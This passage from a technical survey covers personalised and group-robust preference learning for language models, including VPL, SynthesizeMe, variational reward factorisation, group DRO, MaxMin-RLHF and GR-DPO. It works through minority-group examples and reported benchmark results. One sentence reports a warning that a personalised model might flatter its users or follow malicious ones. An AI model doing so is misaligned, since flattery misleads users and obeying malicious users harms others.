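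Kim and Kim diagnose collapse by reversing every choice a user made and running the encoder again. The mean should change sign while the variance stays roughly the same, but a collapsed encoder gives the same output as before. On a toy dataset where two types of user differ only over dogs and cats, VPL worked with the smaller Llama model (99.7% accuracy) and collapsed with the larger one (75.3%).

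A strong KL penalty does not fully explain the collapse, because with two simulated users, VPL collapsed at the weakest of the three KL weights but not at the middle one. Active entries also did not guarantee better predictions. With the smaller model and the middle weight, 88% of the entries were active, but the differences between users' vectors hardly helped to predict their choices, and accuracy was only 0.1 points above Bradley–Terry.

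The remedy, swap-guided preference learning, changes three things:

- A small extra loss, ½(1 + cos(μ, μ′)), compares the mean μ for a user with the mean μ′ for the fictitious opposite user. It is lowest when the two point in opposite directions. A similar term keeps their variances alike.
- A normalising flow, which is a series of reversible transformations, bends the Gaussian into a more complicated shape. Information that reverses with the choices shifts the vector, and information that stays the same sets its scale.
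- The reward model uses z to stretch and shift the reply's embedding, instead of just attaching z to it, so a clear signal about the user can have more influence than a vague one.

With four users, accuracy rose to 61.6% for the smaller model and 62.2% for the larger one, and most entries of z were active. With two users, the improvement over Bradley–Terry was only about one point. The flow improved accuracy the most. With the larger model, it reached 59.1% alone and 62.1% with either of the other changes, while no combination of the other changes alone passed 57.2%.

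The method was much less useful when it had only a few answers from a user, as is normal for someone who has just signed up. When Kim and Kim gave the smaller model two to four pairs per user, rather than up to eight as in the standard setting, its lead over Bradley–Terry fell from 4.5 points to 1.2.

The fictitious opposite user is also unrealistic. Someone who disagrees with a devout user about prayer will probably still prefer a well-written reply to a garbled one. Reversing every choice reverses that preference too, and the extra loss pushes the encoder to treat the result as the user's mirror image. This does no obvious harm when GPT-4's scores define the users, but real people share many preferences.

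### Results with real users

In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) tested VPL on the preferences of real people. Their benchmark draws on about 720 participants in PRISM and 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two anonymous models. They included only people with at least five preference pairs, kept only questions on which reasonable people might disagree, and dropped pairs on which five AI judges all agreed. They reserved half the users for testing and let each method learn from a test user's earlier conversations before predicting that user's preferences in later ones.

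SynthesizeMe, the method they propose, describes the user in words. A language model speculates about why the user made each choice, and the method keeps the explanations that best help it predict other choices by the same user. The model then writes a short persona from them and selects a few of the user's past choices as examples. A judge model reads all this before deciding which of two new replies the user would prefer. These are the results on PRISM, with the best version of SynthesizeMe for each model:

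| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with no information about the user | 51.7% | 52.8% |
| Judge told the user's demographics | 55.0% | 54.1% |
| Judge with SynthesizeMe | 52.2% | 55.2% |
| Group Preference Optimization | 55.3% | 56.5% |
| VPL | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| Fine-tuned reward model, not personalised | 61.7% | 64.3% |

VPL did better than the other personalised methods in the table but worse than an ordinary reward model given no information about the user. The gap was wider on Chatbot Arena, where VPL scored 55–57% and the ordinary model scored 68–69%. The comparison is uneven because the ordinary model did not need several pairs from each person, so it could train on the full, unfiltered datasets. Still, the results show that a developer can gain more from extra pooled data than from a personal vector.

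Ryan and colleagues conclude that a user's past choices are more useful than their demographics. VPL scored three to four points higher than the judge given demographics, but this is weak evidence because VPL was trained on the data and the judge was only prompted. SynthesizeMe is a fairer comparison because it also works by prompting. With a 70-billion-parameter model, it scored 57.8%, compared with 53.9% for demographics. Its lead shrank to about a point with the 8-billion-parameter model, and with the smallest model demographics did better. Past choices seem to help a judge only if the model is good enough to interpret them.

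One advantage of a persona is that users could read it and object. However, the personas were only loosely tied to individuals. PRISM's participants had written down what they wanted from a chatbot, and GPT-4o-mini was used to compare these statements with the personas from the 70-billion-parameter model. It judged that the persona matched for 56% of users, compared with about 47% when personas were paired with random participants.

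### Sharing patterns between users

VPL estimates each user's vector from that user's answers alone, with a single bell curve around zero as the only background knowledge. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, replace this with a set of patterns that all users share. The reward for user u is

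r(x, y, u) = w₁ φ₁(x, y) + … + w_K φ_K(x, y),

where each φ is a reward function that captures one way of judging replies. The weights w are specific to the user, cannot be negative and add up to 1. There were 12 patterns for PRISM and 8 for the other datasets.

Each pattern has its own Gaussian in the space of hidden vectors. The encoder produces a Gaussian for every pair the user has answered and combines them into one distribution for the user, giving more weight to the more certain ones. A pattern gets more weight the closer its Gaussian is to the user's distribution. The prior is an equal mixture of the K patterns, so the KL term pulls a new user towards the patterns people commonly show instead of a single average.

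The loss also makes predictions more cautious when the patterns disagree about a pair of replies. If D is the weighted average of their reward gaps and V the weighted variance, the predicted probability is

σ( D / √(1 + πV/8) ).

Suppose a user has a weight of 0.7 on a pattern that favours the spiritual reply by 3 and a weight of 0.3 on one that favours the secular reply by 3. Then D is 1.2 and V is 7.56, and the predicted chance of choosing the spiritual reply falls from 77% to 65%.

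Lee and colleagues trained their model on data from half of a demographically balanced set of 1,246 PRISM participants. They tested it on held-out choices from those participants and on choices from the other half. All the methods used the same small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and the ordinary reward model was trained on the same participants' data.

| Reward model | Familiar users | New users |
|---|---|---|
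| Bradley–Terry | 60.0% | 60.2% |
| VPL | 59.6% | 58.8% |
| Variational reward factorisation | 62.1% | 61.6% |

VPL again did worse than the Bradley–Terry model, which ignores the user, even though this time VPL did not have less data. Variational reward factorisation beat both, but its lead over Bradley–Terry for new users was only 1.4 points. On a synthetic dataset with very diverse users, its overall lead was about five points. The shared patterns helped most when the method had the least information about a user. With one answered pair from a new PRISM user, it was 1.9 points ahead of its closest competitor.

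The prior accounts for much of the gain on PRISM. When Lee and colleagues replaced it with the standard Gaussian used in VPL, overall accuracy fell from 61.8% to 60.2%, about the same as Bradley–Terry. Without the cautious loss, accuracy fell to 58.2%.

### Whether the vectors line up with cultures

In the VPL paper's plots, simulated users form clear clusters that match the scoring rules the researchers used to create them. There is only indirect evidence on whether vectors learned from real people's choices would separate Mexicans from Canadians, or religious users from secular ones.

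Ryan and colleagues plotted their written personas so that similar ones lay close together, and found no clear clusters by the demographic categories recorded in PRISM. But a two-dimensional plot can hide structure that exists in more dimensions, and a written persona may leave out information that a vector would capture.

Variational reward factorisation provides similar evidence. When Lee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 describe the patterns learned from PRISM, the labels included "conversational & natural", "direct & structured" and "empathetic & principled". These labels mostly describe style. However, the model based each label on only ten preference pairs from the five users closest to the pattern. A preference for directness could also still be more common in some countries than in others.

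The data may also hide cultural differences, since PRISM's replies varied so little in the values they expressed, and no encoder can recover differences that the choices do not reflect. The best available test would use choices between replies that differ in values. Researchers could try to predict a new user's country from z, and then check whether adding the country to z improves predictions of that user's choices. If it did not, z would already contain any information in the country label that helps predict those choices.

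If the vectors matched countries poorly, that would not in itself be a defect, because people within each country disagree so much. The vector can also capture preferences that a developer would rather not reward. Poddar and colleagues hope that VPL could adapt to collectivist and individualist values, but warn that a personalised model might flatter its users or follow malicious ones. They suggest letting the system's designer list topics on which the system should not personalise.

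### A minority user with few answers

A person who has answered nothing gets the prior, which in practice means the majority's preferences. How quickly their answers overcome it depends on how rare their preferences are. Suppose again that members of group A choose a spiritual reply 10% of the time and members of group B 90% of the time. If group B's share of the population is η, then after a user has chosen the spiritual reply k times in a row, the odds that they belong to group B are

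η/(1 − η) × 9ᵏ.

The table gives the probability, under exact inference, that this user will choose the spiritual reply next time.

| Group B's share | No answers | One answer | Two answers | Three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 65% | 86% | 90% |
| 5% | 14% | 36% | 75% | 88% |
| 1% | 11% | 17% | 46% | 80% |

A member of a 1% minority has to give three such answers before the model favours the reply they want, while a member of the majority doesn't have to give any.

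These predictions are right on average. When group B makes up 5% of the population, most people who choose one spiritual reply are members of group A making an unusual choice. But the errors caused by discounting that first answer fall on the minority. Setting the KL weight to zero would not remove the effect, because an encoder trained to minimise the average loss also learns how common each kind of user is. Poddar and colleagues used a weight of zero in their UltraFeedback experiments. A large weight can make matters worse. Lee and colleagues found that strong regularisation lowered accuracy, and suggest that it keeps the representations of users too close to the prior and suppresses what is specific to them.

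The equal mixture in variational reward factorisation should help here, since it does not treat a pattern as less likely because few people share it. But a small group may never get a pattern of its own, because training fits a fixed number of patterns to reduce the average loss. The weights are also non-negative and add up to 1, so a user's reward gap always lies between the lowest and highest gaps among the patterns. If all 12 patterns favour the secular reply, the model will predict that every user prefers it, however often they have chosen the spiritual reply.

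*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) removes that limit. It also describes each person's reward as a combination of shared features, but it doesn't restrict the coefficients, so a new user can have a negative coefficient on a feature that most people like. The features still come from the people who rated the training data.

Barreto and colleagues also prove a result about how many such people a developer needs. With m raters and n comparisons from each, the gap between a given model's loss on the training data and its loss across the whole population is, with probability 1 − δ and for large m, at most roughly

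√( 2 ln(2/δ) · (V₁/n + V₂) / m ).

V₁ is the average variance of the loss within one rater's comparisons, and V₂ is the variance of the average loss from one rater to another. Collecting more comparisons from the same people shrinks only V₁/n. The part due to V₂ shrinks only with more people, so for a fixed number of comparisons the bound is lowest when each one comes from a newly sampled rater. VPL cannot use just one comparison per rater, because it needs several choices from each person. The same reasoning applies within a minority. A thousand comparisons from each of ten devout raters would describe those ten people precisely but give little information about how other devout people differ from them.

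The choice of questions can put a small group at a further disadvantage. If group B makes up 5% of the population, the bereavement question yields only 0.12 bits of information. A question about reply length that divides users evenly, with equally reliable answers, yields 0.53 bits. A developer who asks two questions and picks them by exact information gain would probably learn about length and formatting. The approximation that Poddar and colleagues use treats all answers as equally likely, which should reduce this bias. The developer could also compute the gain as if the groups were the same size, which would raise the bereavement question to 0.53 bits, but would first have to decide which groups to count.

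## Training objectives that protect the worst-served group

A small group has little influence over a model trained to minimise average loss, even if the reward model takes a group label or a user's own choices as input. The third response to disagreement is to minimise the worst-group loss instead of the average over everybody's comparisons, so the objective improves only when the loss falls for the group that currently has the highest loss. How much this helps depends on whether the groups must receive the same answer or only share a network.

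### The worst-group loss

If L_g is the average loss on the data from group g, the objective is to find the model that minimises

max over g of L_g.

The same objective can be described as a game. The developer picks a model to minimise Σ α_g L_g, and an opponent then picks the group weights α_g to maximise it. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so the opponent can always succeed by putting all the weight on the group with the highest loss. A model that does well in this game does well on any mixture of the named groups, whatever their proportions in the training data, so the method is called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. If the groups have rewards instead of losses, the developer maximises the lowest group average, and the objective is usually called max-min.

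The method used in preference tuning comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019). *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* applied it to three tasks with no cultural content. In one, a network had to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Most waterbirds appeared against water, so a network could do well on average by relying on the background. The four groups were the combinations of bird and background, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, had 56 of the 4,795 training images. The training data recorded each image's group, but the network did not receive it as an input. The other two tasks were recognising hair colour in celebrity photographs, where blond men were rare, and judging whether two sentences contradict each other, where words such as "never" gave a misleading clue.

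The table shows accuracy on the worst group, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Task | Ordinary training | Small groups weighted up | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| Hair colour | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| Sentence pairs | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

Weighting each group by the inverse of its size achieved most of the gain on the two image tasks. On the sentence pairs, it did worse than ordinary training, apparently because it overemphasised a rare group at the expense of the others. Group size is a poor guide to the right weights when some groups are harder to learn than others. Group DRO instead sets the weights from the groups' losses.

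The gains also depended on stopping the network from memorising its training data. Under standard settings, the hair-colour network classified nearly every training image correctly, so every group's training loss was close to zero and group DRO had almost no differences between groups to correct. Both ordinary training and group DRO scored 41.1% on the worst group at test time. With a penalty on large network weights 1,000 times stronger, ordinary training scored 37.8% and group DRO 86.7%. Because small groups are the easiest to memorise, Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. On the bird images, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy by about three points. A developer with only a few hundred comparisons from a small community would face the same risk that the model fits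 those comparisons well but performs poorly for new people.

### Sharing an answer or sharing a network

A waterbird is a waterbird on any background, so a perfect classifier would serve all four groups. The two groups in the bereavement example want different replies to the same message, and no single reply is right for both. These are the results of three ways of training a reward model for them:

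| Training | Group A's loss | Group B's loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.41 | 1.24 | 0.57 |
| Lowest worst-group loss, one shared reward | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Conditioned on the group | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

With a shared reward, anything that lowers group B's loss raises group A's. The worst-group loss is lowest when the two groups' losses are equal, which happens when the reward gap is zero and both losses are ln 2, or 0.69. Group B's loss falls by more than group A's rises, but the average loss still increases because group A is four times as large.

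The zero gap doesn't depend on the size of either group or the strength of its majority. Suppose only 51% of group B preferred the spiritual reply, while 90% of group A still preferred the secular one. Any gap in favour of the secular reply would push group B's loss above 0.69, and any gap in favour of the spiritual reply would push group A's loss above it. The gap would therefore stay at zero, so a group with only a slight preference could cancel the clear preference of another. This result is for a single pair of replies. In real training, the objective averages each group's loss over many prompts, so a group can lose on one prompt and gain on another.

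Conditioning on the group removes the conflict. Each group has its own reward gap, and lowering one group's loss need not raise the other's. The groups then compete only for the network's limited parameters and for attention during training. Ramesh and colleagues prove a result that makes this precise. When the prompt includes the group, the policy that maximises the lowest group's reward, net of the KL penalty, can have the same form as the ordinary solution:

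π(y|x, g) ∝ π₀(y|x, g) · exp(r(x, y, g)/β).

A group-conditioned model can give each group its own policy. If the model had enough capacity and data to learn the best policy for every group, training for the worst-served group would bring no further benefit. Such training helps only because real networks and datasets are limited.

### MaxMin-RLHF: one policy for everybody

Chakraborty and colleagues address the case where everyone gets the same policy. Their impossibility result includes a lower limit on what a group loses when a developer tunes the policy against a pooled reward. Measured by the group's own reward minus the KL penalty, the policy falls short of the best one for that group by at least

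λ/(64 β² L) · ε(1 − η)/D².

Here η is again the group's share of the annotators, ε is how distinctive its choices are, and D, λ and L are constants that depend on the model. The bound rises as the group becomes smaller or its choices more distinctive. Halving β, which lets the trained policy move further from the reference policy, quadruples the bound.

Giving each group its own reward model corrects the rewards, but one policy must still answer everybody. Chakraborty and colleagues propose choosing the policy that maximises

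min over u of [average of r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where r_u is the reward model for group u. They took the idea from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which judges an arrangement by how well off its worst-off member is.

MaxMin-RLHF does not require group labels, but it does need a record of which comparisons came from the same person, and the developer must decide how many groups to look for. It starts with one reward model per group. It then repeatedly assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices and retrains each model on the annotators assigned to it. Once the assignments settle, the method tunes the policy. In each round, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and takes a reinforcement learning step to increase that group's reward. Each group consists of people who make similar choices, and may not correspond to any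 culture.

Training on rewards can give a different result from minimising the worst-group loss. Suppose the reference policy gives the secular reply 99% of the time. Under the DPO loss, with a policy that cannot tell the groups apart, a reward gap of zero leaves the policy unchanged, so group B still almost never gets the spiritual reply. If each group has a reward of 2.2 for the reply it favours and 0 for the other, MaxMin-RLHF with β = 0.1 would move the policy to giving each reply half the time. That result assumes both reward models have the same zero point. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on reward gaps, so it does not fix that point.

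Giving each reply half the time raises group B's chance of getting its preferred reply from 10% to 50% and lowers group A's from 90% to 50%. Max-min looks better when a compromise exists. If each group values a suitable reply at 8 and an unsuitable one at 2, choosing between them at random gives each group 5 on average. Max-min would instead select a reply that offered both religious and secular comfort if both groups valued it at 6.

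The smaller of the two experiments in the MaxMin-RLHF paper allowed a compromise of this sort. The researchers trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews for two simulated groups. A sentiment classifier stood in for the 80% who wanted positive reviews, and a rule that preferred the shorter text stood in for the 20% who wanted concise ones. Ordinary pooled training produced positive but long-winded reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. A review can be both, so the experiment shows that pooled training can overlook a compromise, but it does not test a real conflict.

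The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, and GPT-4 simulated annotators who followed different written preferences. Each group had 30 simulated users for training and 10 for testing. The method sorted all of them correctly after four rounds. When the two groups supplied equal amounts of data, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70% accuracy. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy was 42% for the second group and 72% for the first.

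The researchers then tuned policies for three pairs of groups and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with the original model's. The table gives each group's win rate. In the last row, the second group is the minority.

| Training | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| One reward, groups of equal size | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
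| One reward, ten to one | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF did better for both groups in every pair, but comparing it with the last row overstates its advantage. It seems to have learned its reward models from equal numbers of users in each group, so the middle row is the fairer baseline. It beat that baseline by 8 points for one group and by 1 to 3 points for the other five. The test had only 50 prompts, so each prompt accounts for about 2 points.

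### When the worst-off group is also small

Training on equal numbers of users avoids a problem minorities would face in practice, where they supply less of the data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review experiment with different group sizes. Under MaxMin-RLHF, the minority's results approached the majority's only when the minority supplied about 20% of the data. Each group's reward model learns only from that group's comparisons, and its error shrinks roughly with the square root of their number. A group with 1% of the data therefore has about ten times the error it would have if all the data were its own. Training then optimises the policy for an inaccurate estimate of what the group wants.

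Their remedy is to let the groups share part of the reward model. A shared layer learns a small set of traits from everybody's comparisons, and each group learns only how much weight to put on each trait. In another version of the film-review test, the majority wanted concise reviews and the minority wanted reviews that were positive and concise. These were the minority's average scores, where a policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.81:

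| Minority's share of the data | MaxMin-RLHF | Shared traits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 |

Sharing did not always help. On school mathematics problems, where the majority wanted brief solutions and the minority wanted long, step-by-step ones, sharing raised the minority's score from 0.14 to 0.29 when the minority supplied 5% of the data. At 15% and 20%, separate reward models did slightly better. When a minority has enough data of its own, a model that describes its preferences in terms learned mainly from other people may fit them less well. Both tests again used simulated groups that had a preference in common, which the method exploits.

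### GR-DPO and GR-IPO: a policy that knows the group

Ramesh and colleagues apply the worst-group objective to a policy that receives the group in its prompt, and they do so without a separate reward model. Let h be the change in the log odds of the chosen reply over the rejected one, relative to the reference policy:

h = ln [π(y⁺|x, g)/π₀(y⁺|x, g)] − ln [π(y⁻|x, g)/π₀(y⁻|x, g)].

The two variants of group-robust preference optimisation then minimise

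GR-DPO: max over g of the average of −ln σ(βh) in group g,

GR-IPO: max over g of the average of (h − 1/(2β))² in group g.

GR-DPO uses the ordinary DPO loss within each group. GR-IPO uses the loss from identity preference optimisation (IPO), which other researchers designed to stop DPO from overfitting. Many datasets contain each pair of replies only once, so the chosen reply appears to win every time. Increasing h then always lowers the DPO loss, and the policy may end up never giving the rejected reply, however strong the KL penalty. IPO instead gives h a fixed target. With β = 0.1, the target is 5, and if 90% of a group choose one reply and 10% choose the other, the best value of h is 4.

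The training algorithm plays both sides of the game. It starts with a policy and a weight for each group, and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a group at random, in proportion to its share of the data, and then draw one of its preference pairs.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η · loss · N/N_g), where N is the total number of pairs, N_g is the number from this group, and η is a step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
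4. Adjust the policy to reduce the loss on the pair, and scale the adjustment by the group's new weight times N/N_g.

The factor N/N_g compensates for small groups appearing less often. A group with a fifth of the data appears a fifth of the time, but each appearance counts five times as much. The weights carry over from step to step, so each group's weight reflects all its losses so far.

In the bereavement example, suppose both groups start with a weight of 0.5, the pooled losses are 0.41 for group A and 1.24 for group B, and the step size is 1. If the algorithm uses each group's average loss instead of the loss on a single pair, one update multiplies group A's weight by exp(0.41) = 1.51 and group B's by exp(1.24) = 3.46. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives about 0.30 for group A and 0.70 for group B.

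If the groups must share one reward and the model refits completely to these weights, it now favours the spiritual reply, and group A becomes the worse-served group. The next two updates bring the weights to 0.42 and 0.58, then to 0.47 and 0.53. They settle at 0.5 each, where the reward gap is zero. If the policy receives the group in its prompt, both losses can fall to 0.33. Equal losses multiply both weights by the same factor, so rescaling returns them to their previous values. Real training uses much smaller steps to keep the weights from swinging back and forth, and the step size in the test on countries below was 0.0000005.

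### What the convergence result covers

Ramesh and colleagues prove that after T steps, the expected gap between the algorithm's worst-group loss and the lowest possible worst-group loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Halving the gap therefore takes four times as many steps. The proof requires the loss to be bounded and convex in the model's parameters. Convexity means that training can't get stuck at a local minimum worse than the global one.

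A log-linear policy meets this condition. It gives each response a probability proportional to exp(θ · φ(x, y)), where φ is a fixed list of features and θ holds the parameters. A language model has this form when all its layers except the last are frozen. The guarantee does not extend to tuning a whole network. It applies to the parameters averaged over all the steps, but the algorithm returns those from the final step.

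Small groups slow the algorithm down. The bound in the proof grows with √(N/N_min), where N_min is the size of the smallest group. The algorithm needs 20 times as many steps to reach the same guarantee when the smallest group supplies 1% of the pairs as when it supplies 20%.

### The comparison with reweighting by group size

A developer could avoid the game and weight each preference pair by the inverse of its group's size. Ramesh and colleagues compared this weighting with their method on synthetic data, using two groups, 300 pairs and 20 runs. The groups differed in size (20% and 80% of the pairs), in how easy their preferences were to learn, or in both.

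When the groups differed only in size, reweighting by size did nearly as well as the robust methods, and in one version it matched GR-IPO exactly. When the groups were the same size but one was harder to learn, reweighting changed nothing because both groups already had equal weight, and the robust methods reached a lower worst-group loss. Their advantage was largest when the groups differed in both size and difficulty.

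In one set of runs, GR-IPO had a lower worst-group loss than plain IPO on held-out data but selected worse actions for the worst-off group. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. GR-DPO did not have this problem in those runs.

### Five countries

To test on real opinions, Ramesh and colleagues tuned Gemma-2B on GlobalOpinionQA questions answered in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The number of questions ranged from 309 for China to 712 for Japan. The prompt named the country and listed the possible answers, and the model had to reply with a letter. After supervised fine-tuning, the researchers compared GR-IPO with plain IPO over five training runs.

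GR-IPO had a lower worst-group loss and a higher worst-group accuracy, and it narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served countries. During training it moved weight to the two countries on which the model had performed worst from the start. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data of the five, so reweighting by size would have given its questions less weight than those of any other country. The researchers did not test reweighting by size on Gemma, so the evidence that GR-IPO does better than simple reweighting comes from the synthetic data.

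The test is a limited guide to cultural preferences. For each question, the researchers treated the country's most popular answer as the chosen response and a random other answer as the rejected one. A country that split 42% to 31% would produce the same kind of pair as a unanimous one, so the training data did not show how much people within a country disagreed. Nobody compared two chatbot replies, and the test sets were small. The Chinese test set, a tenth of that country's data, had about 31 questions.

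### The cost to the average

Ramesh and colleagues say that their method offers no significant advantage when groups supply similar amounts of data and are about equally hard to learn. They also warn that concentrating on the worst group can be too conservative and harm average performance. To soften it, they propose minimising

(1 − χ) · Σ μ_g L_g + χ · max over g of L_g,

where the μ_g are fixed weights and χ runs from 0 (ordinary training) to 1 (full protection of the worst group).

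In the bereavement example with one shared reward, let μ be each group's share of the population. Setting χ to 0.2 shrinks the reward gap in favour of the secular reply from 1.05 to 0.46. Group B's loss falls from 1.24 to 0.90, group A's rises from 0.41 to 0.54, and the average rises from 0.57 to 0.61. From χ = 0.375 upwards, the gap is zero, as it is with full protection, so a developer who set χ to 0.5 as a compromise would get full protection instead. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of χ to future work.

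Protecting the worst-served group can lower average performance, but the reason differs between the two settings. When all groups get the same answer, some of this loss is unavoidable because the groups want opposite things. If the policy is instead told which group a user belongs to, a lower average means that training devoted network capacity or time to one group when it would have helped other groups more.

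### Tests on human cultural data

Few such tests date from 2025 and 2026, and much of the new work develops the objective without them. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) guards against general shifts in preferences and has no named groups. *TPO* (2026) adds protection against shifts in each group's prompts and choices. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) use the game to train a policy that takes instructions such as "80% harmless, 20% helpful". The opponent keeps shifting training towards the mixtures that the policy currently serves worst. They found that a fixed selection of mixtures that worked for harmlessness and helpfulness failed for humour and helpfulness, which supports choosing the emphasis during training. But their groups are mixtures of objectives scored by reward models, not cultures.

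The closest recent test with a single shared policy is *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, April 2026), which tuned three small models, the largest with 3 billion parameters, on two datasets of survey questions, one covering countries and the other American demographic groups. The model had to state what share of people would choose each answer, and each group's reward measured how close this came to the group's own distribution. At each step, the researchers combined the groups' rewards in one of three ways: the average, the lowest, or an adaptive combination that gives more weight to groups with a history of low rewards.

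The adaptive weight is proportional to exp((1 − past reward)/0.1). Two groups with average past rewards of 0.8 and 0.7 get weights of 0.27 and 0.73. Every group keeps some weight, whereas training on the lowest reward alone ignores every group but one. The adaptive method raised the worst group's score by up to 28% compared with averaging. In most settings it also had a higher overall score than training on the lowest reward alone, which suggests that a developer can protect the worst group without ignoring the others.

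Srewa and colleagues took their targets for both training and evaluation from a separate model, which was trained on the surveys to predict each group's answers. If that model misjudged a country, a policy could score well by making the same mistake. The policy's task was to report a distribution of opinion, which is easier for groups to share than a single reply to a bereaved person.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) addresses a related problem, choosing among finished models, with votes from real users of LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). One way it grouped users was by the language of their prompts. For the five pairs of models that divided groups most, two randomly drawn groups preferred different models 42% to 47% of the time, typically because users writing in English preferred one model and those writing in Chinese, Polish or Russian preferred the other. The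 paper's method assigns each user a model at random, with probabilities chosen to protect the worst-served group. On held-out votes, it raised the win rate in that group and slightly lowered it in the best-served ones. This is evidence that the trade can be favourable, but the method selects models and does not train them.

Another 2026 study, *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* by Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (not the team behind Group Preference Optimization), casts doubt on shared parameters as the main source of unequal results. It used ordinary DPO to tune four models to 13 American demographic groups, with preference pairs drawn from the groups' answers to Pew surveys. Each group had its own adapter, a small set of added parameters. Within each comparison, such as Democrats and Republicans, every group had the same questions and the same number of pairs.

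After tuning, the models favoured every group's most common answer more often, but the gap between the best- and worst-served groups widened in every comparison. The models matched Democrats better than Republicans before tuning, and that gap roughly doubled. They also matched men better than women at first, but their match with women improved about three times as much and ended up better than their match with men. The widening was statistically clear for politics, gender and marital status, but not for education or income.

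These groups shared neither an answer nor an adapter, so they did not compete during training. A worst-group objective would have had no tradeoff between them to adjust, though the developer could have used it to decide where to collect more data. Even then, more data might not close the gap, because some groups' answers may be harder to predict. Worst-group loss cannot distinguish a neglected group from an unpredictable one, which is why there are alternatives such as excess loss, or the comparison in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) between a group's welfare and the best it could have had.

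## How to tell which group is worst served

The group with the highest loss may not be the group furthest from its own best result, or the one whose members gain least from the replies they receive. Choosing between these measures is partly a statistical question and partly a moral one.

### High loss with nothing to gain

Suppose a reward model takes the group as an input and serves two groups, one divided and one united. Members of the divided group split 55–45 over a typical pair of replies. The model's average loss on this group is 0.69, the lowest possible when the only information about a person is their group (−0.55 ln 0.55 − 0.45 ln 0.45). In the united group, 90% choose the same reply, but the model gives that choice a probability of only 56%. Its average loss on this group is 0.60 and could be 0.33.

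The group whose members disagree with each other always has the higher loss, so group-robust preference optimisation puts nearly all the weight on people whom further training can't help.

The repair is to subtract the part of the loss that no model could avoid. A group's excess loss is

L_g − L_g*,

where L_g* is the lowest loss that any model in the class could reach on that group. The divided group's excess loss is 0 and the united group's is 0.27, so training that minimises the largest excess loss works on the united group. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, proposed this objective. They prove that minimising the worst raw loss can select a model with a worst excess loss of 0.21 when 0.03 was available.

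Excess loss also avoids a problem that arises when all groups share one reward. Under worst-group loss, one group's 51% preference for the spiritual reply can cancel another group's 90% preference for the secular one. Minimising the larger of the two groups' excess losses instead gives a reward gap of 0.90 in favour of the secular reply, which corresponds to a predicted 71% chance that people choose it. Each group's loss is then 0.11 above its own minimum.

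Subtracting the minimum can backfire, however. In an example adapted from Agarwal and Zhang, a developer has three models to choose from:

| | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Larger loss | Larger excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Model 3 | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Excess loss selects model 2, although model 3 is almost as good for group 1 and far better for group 2. This happens because group 1's excess loss is measured against model 1, and only a model useless to group 2 can match model 1's performance for group 1.

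A group's lowest possible loss also depends on what information the model receives about its members. If 56% of a country's people belong to a secular community that chooses the secular reply nine times in ten, and 44% to a religious one that does the reverse, the country splits 55–45 in favour of the secular reply. The lowest possible loss for the country is 0.69 if the model receives only the country and 0.33 if it also receives the community. A model may therefore show zero excess loss for a group only because the developer defined the groups too broadly.

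### What it costs to find a group's best loss

Nobody knows L_g*, the lowest achievable loss for group g, in advance. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) runs a separate optimisation for each group to find it. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) avoids these extra runs and was nearly twice as fast on a task with celebrity photographs. It reduced excess loss slightly less than the slower method did on the original data, and by about the same amount when the groups differed in noise.

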